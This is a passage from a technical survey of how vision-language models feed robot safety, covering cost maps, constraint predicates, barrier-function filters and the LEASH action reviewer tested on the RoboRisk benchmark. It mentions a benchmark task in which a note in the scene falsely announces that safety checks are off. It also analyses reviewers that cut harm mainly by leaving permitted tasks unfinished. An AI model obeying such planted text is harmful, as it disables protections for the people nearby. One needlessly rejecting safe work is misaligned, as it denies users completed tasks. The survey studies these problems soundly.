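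In all of these avoidance tests, the instruction specified what to avoid. The tests show that a model can turn a stated prohibition into a map, which is easier than noticing the hazard itself. In *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation*, Huang, Mees and colleagues (2024) also leave people to choose what to avoid, but they use a simpler map in which each cell is either blocked or free. An operator lists the obstacle types for each robot, and software generates each robot's map from a shared record of the building. A ground robot's list includes tables, but a drone's list omits them because it can fly over them.

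### Letting the model score each object

*IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to decide which objects need protection. The robot has to reach a target on a crowded table, where it may be unable to avoid touching something. It can brush against a soft toy but should not topple a wine glass. GPT-4o, used as a vision-language model, receives a photograph with numbered objects and gives each object a whole number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for objects that tolerate contact less well. In one scene it gave a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8. The model writes no code in this system, and fixed software handles the remaining steps.

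The software puts the scores into a voxel grid and flattens it to a plan view, keeping the highest score at each position. Objects with a score of 5 or less may be pushed, but what happens next depends on the direction. Pushing the bear towards open table is harmless, and pushing it into the wine glass is not. For each point on the edge of a pushable object, the software therefore tries out many slightly different pushes and checks where the object would end up. A push that hits nothing gets a safety score of 1. Bumping another pushable object scores 0.6, bumping a fragile one 0.1 and bumping the target 0.025. A weighted average of these, f, gives the likeliest pushes the most weight, and the final map value is

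$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)(10-10f)$$

where M is the object's score from the model and α sets how much that score counts against the direction of the push.

Suppose the bear has a score of 3 and α is 0.5. For a push from the left, 75% of the weight is on pushes that hit nothing and 25% is on pushes that bump a pushable object, so f = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. The map value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0. For a push from the right, 80% of the weight is on pushes into the wine glass and 20% is on pushes into a pushable object, so f = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The map value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5. In the planner, a push costs 8 plus ten times the map value, so these two pushes cost 28 and 63. Ordinary movement costs 1 per unit of distance, so A\* will take a detour of up to 35 units to push the bear from the left.

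The scoring scale also has a hidden hard limit at 6. The planner rejects any gripper position that overlaps an object with that score or higher, however bad the alternative routes are. The difference between 5 and 6 therefore matters far more than the difference between 8 and 9, and a model that gives a china mug a 5 allows the robot to push it.

In 20 simulated scenes, this planner succeeded in 73.75% of trials, against 15.75% for A\* with all contact forbidden. To count as a success, a trial had to meet four conditions:

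- the gripper finished within 1 cm of the target;
- the scores of all the objects it had touched added up to less than 10;
- contact lasted less than 100 seconds in total;
- no object that a person had marked as unsafe to touch moved 10 cm or more.

These conditions are fairly loose, since a wine glass that slides 9 cm still passes. The second condition also uses the model's own scores, which favours a planner that minimises those scores.

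Most of the improvement came from allowing contact at all, and much less came from the model's scores for objects. When Ling and colleagues set every object's score to 0, leaving the planner without information about which objects were fragile, it still succeeded in 65% of trials. The model's scores therefore account for about 9 of the 58 percentage points between the collision-free planner and the full system. The directional part, which needs no language model, seems to contribute more, since removing it while keeping the model's scores lowered success to 57.5%. The collision-free planner also moved the fragile objects slightly less, by 1.93 cm on average compared with 2.51 cm, though it reached the target in only 23% of trials.

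On a real arm, the system succeeded in 61% of trials. Ling and colleagues trained a competing method on labelled photographs and specified in words what it could touch. Its success rate was 49% with familiar objects and 40% with new ones. The real robot followed its plan without observing the scene again, so it could not react if an object rolled or fell.

### Hazards that depend on what the arm is carrying

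Each contact score is assigned to one object, so it cannot represent a hazard that depends on two objects, such as the cup and the laptop. The flattened map also discards height, so it cannot mark the air above the laptop.

Lee and colleagues ask a model about pairs of objects, one carried and one stationary. For a cup of water carried near a laptop, it returns six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction from the laptop (above, below and the four sides), and a distance over which the risk fades. Software stores the answers for reuse. The models seem to be good at judging whether a pair is risky. Three of them matched human ratings in 27, 28 and 29 of 30 cases, although all three got the same pair wrong when the carried and stationary objects were swapped.

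How the weights become penalties is less reassuring. The software first multiplies each weight by a shielding factor A, explained below. It then converts the result, u, with the function

$$\phi(u)=50u+(10^6-50)\,u^{200}$$

and reduces the penalty with distance. The large power is there to make weights close to 1 act almost like a hard limit while keeping every number finite. With no shielding, it gives these penalties:

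| Weight from the model | Penalty next to the object |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 83 |
| 0.99 | about 134,000 |
| 0.999 | about 819,000 |

A model that answers 0.99 instead of 0.90 raises the penalty about 3,000 times, and it is doubtful that models distinguish between those values precisely enough to justify such a large difference. VoxPoser's problem with rescaling is also worse here. Lee and colleagues normalise each scene's map before planning and then multiply it by a fixed weight of 1,000. If normalising divides by the largest value, one pair at 0.999 reduces a hazard at 0.60 to 0.04 even after the multiplication, which gives the planner almost no reason to avoid that hazard. Their planning tests would not have shown this because each scene had only one kind of hazard.

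The shielding factor, A, is the straight-line distance to the hazard divided by the length of the shortest route through free space. With a table over the laptop, one point was 23 cm away in a straight line but 39.5 cm away by the free route, so A was 0.58. Shielding reduced the risk there to about three millionths of its original value. That is sensible for a solid table, but the power of 200 in the formula makes the effect abrupt. An obstacle that lengthens the route by 2% cuts the strongest penalties by about 98%, even though such a small obstacle might not stop much water.

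*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to fill in a form based on the scene and the task. The form lists the two objects, the type of hazard and one of five relations to avoid, such as "above" or "between". The method uses no numerical weights from the model. To keep the cup from passing above the laptop, software takes the 3D points on the laptop's surface, extends them upwards into a pillar and smooths the result. While the arm moves, a controller bends its path around the pillar.

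This method also accounts for the size of the cup. The software draws a box around the held object, checks the corners, the centre of each face and the middle of the box, and bases its response on the point deepest in the risk region. It would therefore make a correction if the cup's rim hung over the keyboard, even if the gripper stayed outside the pillar. The software still does not check the rest of the arm this way.

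In simulation, the robot put the cup beside the laptop without entering the space above the laptop in 60% of runs, compared with 10% for a controller that only avoided collisions. On a real arm, the full method succeeded in five of five runs and the collision-only controller in one of five. In a second real task, in which raw steak could drip on other food, the full method succeeded safely in four of five runs and the collision-only controller again in one. These trials are few, but their instructions, unlike those in VoxPoser's trials, never mention the hazard. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used GPT-4o, which missed 7.5% of hazards in a preliminary test, while GPT-6 missed 3.8%.

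### Multiplying judgments and keeping them current

VoxPoser adds the parts of its map, so enough progress can always outweigh a hazard. *RECAST* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them instead. Its robot has four legs and no arm, so the results are about navigation, but this way of combining the parts is not specific to walking.

A vision-language model makes four judgments about the view ahead: how suitable each surface is for walking on, how risky each object is, which direction to prefer and which gaps between objects the robot can fit through. Vision models locate the surfaces and objects in the image, and software combines the judgments into a score for each position:

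$$M=\frac{1}{1.3}\times M_{\text{terrain}}\times(1-M_{\text{risk}})\times M_{\text{heading}}\times M_{\text{gap}}$$

Higher scores are better. The first three judgments run from 0 to 1, and the gap term runs from 1 to 1.3, so it can reopen a narrow passage that the risk term would otherwise close. If an object's risk is 0.9 at some position, the score there cannot exceed 0.1, no matter how good the ground is or how directly the route leads to the goal. If the risk is 1, the score is always 0. Ma and colleagues' safety-instructed reward for their running robot is a product of the same kind.

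The model takes seconds to answer, and people move in that time, so the system keeps two maps. One holds all four judgments about the frame sent to the model, which is typically one to three seconds old. For the other, software reruns the vision models on the current image and reuses the model's earlier scores, so a pedestrian's penalty moves with the pedestrian. VoxPoser's cached code served the same purpose. In 85 simulated episodes in a hospital, an office, a warehouse and outdoors, the full system reached its goal in 77.6% of episodes and had a collision in 22.4%. A version retrained to use only the older map reached its goal in 65.9% and had a collision in 32.9%.

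Cho and colleagues also added the judgments one at a time:

| Judgments in the map | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 58.8% | 35.3% |
| Terrain and risk | 69.4% | 34.1% |
| Terrain, risk and heading | 74.1% | 22.4% |
| All four | 77.6% | 22.4% |

Surprisingly, the risk map hardly reduced collisions. The large drop came with the preferred direction, possibly because the model gives a direction a high score only if the way is also clear, so the heading map contains some information about obstacles too. In 35 runs on a campus, a real robot using the system reached its goal in 77.1% of runs and collided in 28.6%, compared with 45.7% and 42.9% for the best earlier method. That collision rate is still far too high for a robot that carries anything hot or fragile, and the map omits any object that the vision models miss.

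In this system, a neural network takes the map as input and proposes ten paths, and the system then uses the map again to score them and choose one. When Cho and colleagues instead chose the path the network was most confident in, success fell from 77.6% to 14.1% and collisions rose to 29.4%. This is partly because the network was trained to imitate recorded walks and not to head for a goal. Even so, a network that takes the map as input does not necessarily act on it.

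In *MOSAIC*, Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that turns images and instructions directly into arm movements, without a separate avoidance map. They trained it to outline obstacles and attend to those close to the arm. In cluttered simulated scenes, success rose from 52.7% to 57.8%, but the collision rate also rose, from 39.7% to 44.8%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the improved policy attempts and completes more manipulations, and so has more chances to hit something. They did not compare it with a planner that uses an avoidance map. An engineer could raise the map's weight in such a planner to try to reduce collisions, but a trained policy has no such setting.

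RECAST can also veto paths. The software discards a path if the score for roughly the worst tenth of its positions on the current map is below a threshold, however good the rest is. It also discards any path that lies entirely over ground the camera cannot see. If all ten paths fail, the robot stops. In one test at night, a person was blocking the pavement and the instruction said never to step onto the grass. Every path crossed either the grass or the space around the person, so the robot stood still. When the instruction allowed the grass if the pavement was blocked, the robot walked around the person. The threshold was 0.35 in simulation and 0.15 on the real robot, so the veto was more permissive on the real robot, where a collision could do damage.

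## Prohibitions written as hard limits

In RECAST, a low score on the map rules out a path, but the score combines graded judgments, so someone still has to choose the threshold. Some prohibitions need no grading. A person who tells a robot to stay out of the kitchen while an animal is in there means that it should stay out however long the detour is.

A language model should translate a prohibition into a hard limit once, and a search algorithm should enforce it from then on. Language models are good at turning a sentence into a short program, but they may ignore a rule in the prompt when they choose a whole sequence of moves themselves. Search algorithms can't interpret the sentence, but A\* is proven to either return the shortest permitted path on a finite grid or establish that there is none. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* applies a related principle, using software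 that verifies obstacle avoidance throughout a task.

### From an instruction to a forbidden region

Seffo and colleagues call their method Safe Trajectory Planning with Restrictions, or STPR. It works as follows:

1. A prompt describes the scene and the prohibition, including coordinates and other numbers, and specifies the name and arguments of the function to write.
2. The model writes a constraint predicate in Python and a second function that returns a box enclosing the forbidden region.
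3. Software draws random points from the box and keeps those for which the predicate is true. These points act as imaginary obstacles. Walls and furniture get sampled points too.
4. A\* or RRT\* searches for a path and discards any position that has a sampled point within the robot's radius, R.

The simulated robot had no sensors that could detect the hazards. In one scenario it had to stay out of a security camera's field of view, and in another it had to avoid a hidden hole. In a third, an animal was in the kitchen, and the model's function closed off the kitchen entrance. In the last, the robot had to use another door to avoid the heat of a fireplace. The camera and kitchen scenarios had no permitted route, so the correct answer was to report that.

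STPR gave a correct answer in all ten runs of every scenario with both A\* and RRT\*. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from July 2024, wrote the functions. For comparison, Seffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, from May 2024, and o3-mini-high, from early 2025, a labelled floor plan and asked each to list the points of a path. Both avoided the hole in all ten runs, though GPT-4o's path was 14.0 m long, compared with 9.95 m for STPR with A\*. In the other three scenarios, neither model succeeded more than once in ten runs.

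This comparison alone is a little unfair to the models, which had to read the walls off an image and were told to answer concisely without explanation. Both models are also old by now, so their failures are weak evidence of how well a current model would draw a path. A different test gives a better comparison. Seffo and colleagues had several models write STPR's functions, which only required them to describe the forbidden region. GPT-4o succeeded in all four scenarios, including the three in which it had almost always failed to draw a valid path. The task was still too hard for a Llama model with one billion parameters, which failed in all four.

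The tests cover only four instructions, and the prompts gave the language model much of the information it needed. The fireplace prompt supplied the fire's coordinates, its heat intensity, a dissipation factor and two safety thresholds, and it asked for a hemispherical model of the heat. As in VoxPoser's avoidance tests, the language model did not have to notice the hazard, and here it did not have to estimate how hot the fire was either.

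Seffo and colleagues also report that STPR outperformed a modified version of VoxPoser that lacked the cost maps and generated programs. This version complied only in the hole scenario. They attribute this to VoxPoser's reliance on outlines of visible objects, which cannot represent a camera's cone of vision. But the original's generated programs could write a cone into its grid, given the camera's position and angle, so the result is better read as a comparison with object outlines alone.

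### What the search guarantees

A\* guarantees that its path avoids the positions it treats as blocked. In STPR, these are the positions close to a sampled point, and they may not include every position the predicate forbids.

The chance of a gap is easy to calculate. Suppose the forbidden region has volume V and software scatters K points evenly at random inside it. Take a position deep enough inside that the whole ball of radius R around it is forbidden. Each point misses the ball with probability 1 − (4/3)πR³/V, so the probability that all K miss it is about

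$$P(\text{gap})\approx\exp\!\Big(-\frac{K}{V}\cdot\frac{4}{3}\pi R^3\Big).$$

In a hypothetical example, V is 32 m³, roughly the volume of a hemisphere 2.5 m in radius, and R is 0.2 m. The second column below gives the result, and the other columns give STPR's success rates with A\* in its own scenarios.

| Points sampled (K) | Chance of a gap, invented region | STPR: camera and fireplace | STPR: hole and kitchen |
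|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 100% | 100% |

The invented numbers are not STPR's, so only the pattern can be compared, and it matches STPR's results. The camera and fireplace regions are large, so 100 points leave them mostly empty, while the same 100 points fill the small regions around the hole and the kitchen entrance. STPR never failed at K = 1,000, even though a third of positions could be gaps, because the robot needs an unbroken chain of gaps from one side of the region to the other, and such chains become rare as the gaps become fewer.

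The 35% figure is also too low for positions at the region's edge. Half the ball may lie outside the region there, which raises the chance of a gap at K = 1,000 to 59%. A wheeled robot is always at such an edge if the forbidden region stops at the floor.

The only error that missing points can cause is to leave forbidden ground open. So if A\* finds no path on its grid, none exists there under the predicate as written, but a path it does find may run through a gap. Raising K to 10,000 makes this very unlikely in the example, and in STPR's scenarios it added six to nine seconds to the total time. A larger K would not help if the model drew the enclosing box too small, because the part of the region outside the box would never get any points.

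A planner could skip the sampling and call the predicate directly at each position. This would leave no gaps, but the planner would need another way to allow for the robot's width. Seffo and colleagues chose point clouds because existing robot mapping software uses them.

STPR tests each position the search visits, but it does not test the line from one to the next. This does little harm if neighbouring positions are less than 2R apart, because any forbidden point on the line is then within R of one end, and dense samples would have ruled that end out. With R at 0.2 m, steps have to be shorter than 40 cm. Longer steps can jump over a narrow hazard. Seffo and colleagues leave the stretches between waypoints to a second planner, which avoids collisions. A planner of this kind that relies on the robot's sensors would not detect a hole under a carpet, so it would also need the sampled points.

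Both of these problems have simple engineering fixes. The meaning of the instruction is harder. The fireplace prompt gives a heat intensity of 1,000, a dissipation factor of 0.5 and a safe limit of 50, but no formula to connect them. A model could reasonably write:

```python
def is_in_constraints_fireplace(x, y, z):
    d = math.dist((x, y, z), (0.5, 1.10, 0))
    return 1000 * math.exp(-0.5 * d) > 50
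```

This function, invented for illustration, forbids everything within 6.0 m of the fire. Replacing `d` with `d ** 2` inside the exponential shrinks the radius to 2.4 m. Both versions run without error and look physically plausible. A\* would enforce either one equally well, and its proof would still be valid if it were given the wrong one.

Other systems that pass translated instructions to a planner or optimiser have the same weakness. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language that can also express order, such as avoiding one place until the robot has visited another. If the model picks the wrong object or order, the planner solves a different task, so the system translates the formula back into English for a person to check. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) discusses a spacecraft planner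 in which a language model fills in the mission settings, including the size of keep-out zones. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, recovered the settings exactly for 75 of 100 commands. Two rounds of feedback from a checking program raised this to 88, and further rounds did not help. The remaining errors can be well-formed, in which case the checking program accepts them and a trajectory optimiser will then return a valid solution to the wrong problem.

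### Correcting commands while the arm moves

STPR's approach does not carry over directly to an arm. The search would have to cover joint angles as well as positions in a room, and a grid with only 20 settings for each of seven joints has 1.28 billion cells. RRT\* works better with so many dimensions. But no planner of this kind helps when a trained policy or a person with a joystick issues the commands, because there is no path to plan in advance. A safety filter can then enforce a hard limit by checking each command just before the arm carries it out.

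Many such filters use a control barrier function. This is a smooth function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive where the state is safe and negative where it is not. The filter accepts a command u only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach. At the boundary h is 0, so the command must not reduce it any further. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality therefore stays in safe states. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, every safe state must have some command that satisfies the inequality, as the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) states in its definition.

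Suppose the cup of water is 10 cm from the near edge of the laptop. If h is the distance to that edge in metres and α(h) is 2h per second, the cup may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. If a person commands 0.3 m/s forwards and 0.1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the forward part to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways part unchanged. At a distance of 1 cm, it allows only 0.02 m/s forwards. The cup slows down and slides along the edge until it clears the corner, after which the filter no longer limits forward motion.

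But if the person pushes straight ahead, the cup gets stuck in front of the laptop, as it did with VoxPoser's greedy search. The filter keeps the robot safe at each moment but does not get the cup to the coaster, the opposite tradeoff from STPR's search.

### Barrier functions from a model's common sense

The filter that Brunke and colleagues ran on a real arm gets its barrier functions from a language model's answers. Software first combines 50 to 200 depth-camera images into a 3D model in which each object has a label. GPT-4o then answers short questions about the held object and each object in the scene, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop, whether the arm should be more cautious near the laptop, and whether the gripper may rotate freely.

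For the answer "above the laptop", software copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets of points. A function g equals 1 on the shape's surface and is larger outside, so h = g − 1 is a barrier function for the gripper's position. There are 12 such relations, including "under" and "around". If the model's output calls for caution, software reduces α, which limits how fast the gripper may approach the surface. In one demonstration, α was reduced from h² to ¼h², which cut the permitted rate of approach to a quarter.

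At each step the filter then solves

$$u_{\text{cert}}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{cmd}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i(q,u)\ge-\alpha_i\big(h_i(q)\big)\ \text{for every } i,$$

where u_cmd is the set of joint velocities that the person or policy asked for, q is the set of joint angles and i runs over all the limits. These include the model's limits, collisions with the scene and with the arm itself, and the range of the joints. The result is the permitted command closest to the original one. Because ḣ depends linearly on the joint velocities, a standard solver can find it quickly, and the filter ran 45 times a second.

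The full set of remote-control trials covered eight combinations of scene and held object, with five trajectories each. The semantic filter allowed no violations in any of the 40 trajectories. A filter with only geometric limits allowed none in three of the combinations, but it allowed violations in 31% to 65% of time steps in the other five, including one where the arm carried a lit candle near balloons. In a cluttered scene with 17 objects, Brunke and colleagues had the arm carry a dry sponge and then a cup of water across the table. The semantic filter let the arm carry the sponge over a laptop but made it carry the cup around the laptop.

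In later kitchen trials with trained policies, the filter prevented mistakes such as putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter did not slow people down in a small user study of bottle transport. People steering the arm completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time spent violating the limits fell from 5% to 0%.

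These counts again use the model's own limits. To find out whether the limits were right, Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with a list of more than 50 constraints that they treated as correct. When the model answered one question at a time, it found 99% of the constraints on the list, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were on it. When it had to give all its answers at once, the figures were 78% and 29%. (They adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so the better figures may be somewhat flattering.)

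A model that misses almost nothing but adds two unnecessary limits for every three correct ones is a reasonable choice for safety. It suits hard limits less well than soft penalties, because several unnecessary hard limits together could make the task impossible. The model's answers can also be wrong because of the perception step, which labels each object from a fixed list of categories. An object that is not on the list gets the nearest name on it, and the model then bases its answer on the wrong object.

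Twelve relations are enough for cups and laptops but could not describe a camera's cone of vision, which STPR's free-form Python handled easily. Researchers have also tried approaches between these two. *From Words to Safety* (2025) has a language model fill in predefined constraint templates for a mobile robot, and a safety filter enforces them. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) has the model write the barrier function itself. In simulated driving, different generated functions for the same lane-keeping rule produced trajectories that overlapped completely, which is encouraging, although lane keeping is a very simple safety rule. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) moves furthest from written rules. It trains a filter that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "avoid the" followed by an object's name,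 and contains no written formula that a person could inspect.

### Limits that turn out to be soft

The semantic filter enforces some rules with penalties instead of hard limits. For a cup of water, arguably the most important rule is to keep it upright, and Brunke and colleagues first write this as a strict bound on the gripper's rotation. In the working system they replace the bound with a penalty added to the quantity the filter minimises, because a strict bound made it more likely that no command would satisfy every constraint at once. With the penalty, the gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower when carrying the cup than when carrying a dry sponge. The filter therefore strictly forbids the arm from holding the cup above the laptop, but allows it to tilt the cup if that keeps the motion closer to the person's command.

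Rules called "constraints" can also be implemented as costs rather than hard limits. In *GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model states geometric constraints between parts of objects. To cut a carrot, for example, the knife blade should be perpendicular to the carrot's axis, with the blade's centre about 5 cm above the carrot's centre. Constraints on parts allow rules that constraints on whole objects can't express, such as those that distinguish a knife's dangerous side from its safe one. The model then writes each constraint as a function that returns 0 when the constraint holds and a larger number the further it is from holding. A solver minimises the average of these numbers plus a penalty for moving and turning the gripper.

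That makes the constraints soft penalties. Suppose the only constraint is that the gripper should rise 30 cm. With distances in metres, the violation is the distance remaining, and the motion penalty is 2 times the square of the distance moved. Their sum is lowest at 25 cm, so the gripper stops 5 cm short. The shortfall hardly matters for cutting a carrot, but it would matter if the 30 cm were the clearance above a flame.

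Even a truly hard limit depends on assumptions about the world. If an arm controls its joint velocities directly and the objects around it stay still, stopping always satisfies the barrier inequality, because h stays constant. But if somebody slides a glass into the arm's path, h can fall below 0 while the arm stands still. The inequality then requires the arm to back away at some minimum speed, which may be impossible.

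Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a barrier filter with moving hazards. A vision-language model names the hazard, and the filter keeps five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm away from a sixth around the hazard. The formal guarantee requires a stationary hazard, exact knowledge of the arm and the scene, a safe starting position and continuous control. But the real system estimates shapes from camera images, holds each command for a fixed time and updates the hazard's position only every fifth step.

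Averaged over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a small physical arm, contact with the hazard fell from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16. The simulated collision rate is still far from the theoretical guarantee, so Agarwal treats the reduction as an empirical result. One design choice widens this gap unnecessarily. When no command satisfies all the limits, the software logs the problem and carries out the policy's original command, which leaves the arm without the filter's protection when it may already be too close to the hazard.

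## Asking the model to judge each action instead

A barrier filter only protects against hazards that a person or a model has already turned into a function. The rival view is that nobody can write functions in advance for every hazard in an ordinary kitchen. Handing someone a pan is helpful unless the pan has just been on the stove, and a hot pan can look exactly like a cold one. Lowering a dictionary into a box is harmless unless a cat has jumped in. An engineer could write a predicate for either case after hearing about it, but there will always be another case. A vision-language model can use the current camera images and recent history to judge each action just before the robot performs it, so it doesn't need a complete list of hazards.

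Both examples come from RoboRisk, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026 together with LEASH, a safeguard that works this way. Their scoring method supports the argument. They knew the intended hazard in each of the 92 simulated tasks and could read the simulator's exact state, without camera errors. Each task also had a Python evaluator that tests for events such as a device entering a liquid. But they used the evaluators only as a reference and had a person decide the outcome of every run, because they could not define every possible hazard in advance. If coded checks fall short under those conditions, they will probably fall short on a real table too.

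RoboRisk also has 13 tasks for a physical arm. The tasks are of five kinds:

| What the robot should do | Simulated | Physical | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the instruction | 29 | 3 | Put a phone in a bowl of water |
| Find a safer way | 21 | 4 | Take a cup to a coaster, with a laptop in between |
| React to a change | 15 | 2 | A hand enters the basket that a knife is meant for |
| Ignore text in the scene | 12 | 2 | A note announces that safety checks are off |
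| Remember earlier facts | 15 | 2 | Serve a pear to someone who mentioned a pear allergy |

Each run counts as harmful, a safe success, or safe but incomplete. For the tasks in the top row, refusing counts as a success.

### How LEASH reviews an action

A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra acts as the planner. It receives the camera images and proposes one movement or short skill at a time. A separate model reviews its work at three points, called gates:

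- The task gate reviews the instruction before planning starts, using the current images and any earlier instructions. A rejection ends the task.
- The action gate reviews each proposed movement or skill before the arm carries it out. A rejection sends the planner back to propose something else.
- The commit gate covers steps inside a longer skill that may be impossible to undo. Ordinary code detects that the gripper is about to open or pour, the arm pauses, and the reviewer judges that step.

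At gate k, the reviewer returns a safety score s between 0 and 1, and the software compares it with a threshold τ:

$$\text{allow if } s_k>\tau_k,\qquad \text{reject if } s_k\le\tau_k.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate. The most permissive threshold therefore applies to the steps that are hardest to undo, perhaps because the skill as a whole has already passed the action gate.

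In the earlier example of the cup of water and the laptop, the instruction is harmless, so the task gate should approve it. Suppose the planner proposes carrying the cup straight across and the reviewer gives this a score of 0.2 (the scores here are invented). The arm stays where it is. The planner receives the action gate's rejection, but neither the score nor a reason. It then takes new images and proposes a route around the laptop. If that route scores 0.9, the arm carries the cup to the coaster, and the commit gate reviews the release before the gripper opens. This process doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty weight or write down the laptop's coordinates.

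The planner and the reviewer also share a written policy of 13 rules. The rules require, for example, suitable supports for hot tools and respect for known allergies, and they require the models to treat text in the scene as evidence, not as instructions. The last rule forbids carrying open containers of liquid over moisture-sensitive objects, which covers a laptop, a photo album and an open book.

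### Reviewers fast enough to use

In early tests, GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, took about 20 seconds to review a proposal, and a task needed ten or more reviews. The reviews added over three minutes to runs that otherwise last about four minutes on average.

Decision models made the reviews practical. A decision model answers a fixed question with a score, a choice or a probability, and writes no text. LEASH uses one called Jev by default. Jev's maker, TypeSafe AI, says in its documentation, *Introduction*, that each question should call for a judgment a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a similar product, built with GPT-6 Luna and up to ten times faster. Microsoft has also released one. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, stresses that such models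 need good calibration. Calibration matters in LEASH because a single threshold has to work for knives, candles and cups of water.

A call to Jev or to OpenAI's model takes 1.5 to 2 seconds. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two planners that Zhu and colleagues timed, LEASH lengthened the average run from 245.2 to 249.3 seconds, an increase of 1.66%. Ten calls alone take at least 15 seconds, which is more than this increase, so the rest of the average run must have become shorter, probably because some runs ended early in a refusal. The reviews cost about half a cent of the 79 cents spent per run.

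Jev may not be ideal for the job. TypeSafe AI advises developers to split any question that weighs several independent factors, but LEASH has Jev give one score based on 13 rules. Scoring the action on each rule separately, and rejecting it if any score is too low, would follow the advice better and should take little extra time. The gates also depend on Jev's image input, which is experimental. In its announcement post, *Jev*, TypeSafe AI would not vouch for the feature in production.

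### Less harm, and more unfinished tasks

Harm fell for every planner:

| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, without LEASH | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | not run | not run |
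| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not run | not run | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Each simulation result covers 276 runs, three per task. Some of the remaining harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unstable movement, such as knocking objects over. A reviewer can't easily predict such movement from a proposal that looks sensible.

The overall rate of safe success also rose for every planner, but partly because of refusals. On tasks that the robot was supposed to finish in a safer way, GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs fell from 20 of 63 to none, while its safe completions rose only from 36 to 38. Most of the drop in harmful runs came from leaving tasks unfinished.

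The choice of reviewer made a large difference here:

| Reviewer, with GPT-6 Astra as planner | Time per review | Harmful runs out of 276 | "Safer way" tasks completed safely, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no LEASH) | | 31 | 36 |
| Jev | 1.5–2 s | 0 | 38 |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | 1.5–2 s | 1 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | about 12 s | 0 | 55 |

The lower three rows share a planner and a policy, so the gap is probably due to the reviewer. The fast models presumably reject more good detours. GPT-6 Luna was the best reviewer even though it was the most harmful planner in simulation. Judging a proposed movement seems much easier than producing one, which is encouraging for this approach.

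Reviews helped less when the scene changed during a task. On those tasks, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 8 of 45 runs without LEASH and in 9 of 45 with it. The action gate reviews a skill only before it starts, and the commit gate covers only pouring and opening the gripper. If a hand appears under a knife that is already moving, no gate runs until the next proposal or release.

### How much of this the gates achieved

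Only the planners with LEASH received the written policy. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy without the gates, because a full set of such comparisons would have taken thousands more runs. The fall from 11.23% to 0% is therefore the joint effect of the policy and the gates.

For capable planners, most of the reduction in harm probably came from the policy. When OpenAI's model was the reviewer, the task gate blocked only 4 of the 87 runs in which the robot should have refused the instruction. GPT-6 Astra still caused no harm in any of them, compared with 10 harmful runs without LEASH. The action gate may have prevented a few harmful runs, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that the planner is responsible for most of the safety. On the physical arm, GPT-6 Astra's two harmful runs without LEASH involved carrying milk over a phone and over a power strip. The last rule forbids almost exactly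 this, and an engineer could add it to a planner's instructions without building any gates.

The gates' accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they appear. In simulation with GPT-6 Astra, Jev classified 81% of instructions correctly at the task gate, but approving every instruction would have been correct about 62% of the time, and Jev blocked only about half of the unsafe ones. The action gate's 99.95% accuracy covers only approved actions, because rejected actions never run and their effects can't be observed. GPT-6 Astra's proposals were nearly all safe by that stage, so a gate that approved all of them might have scored almost as well. The labels used to calculate the 99.95% also came from the coded evaluators, which were not reliable enough to decide the outcomes of runs.

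GPT-6 Luna provides better evidence for the gates. It often did not follow the policy, so the reviews probably account for more of its drop from 61% to 13%. Even so, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on the reviewer.

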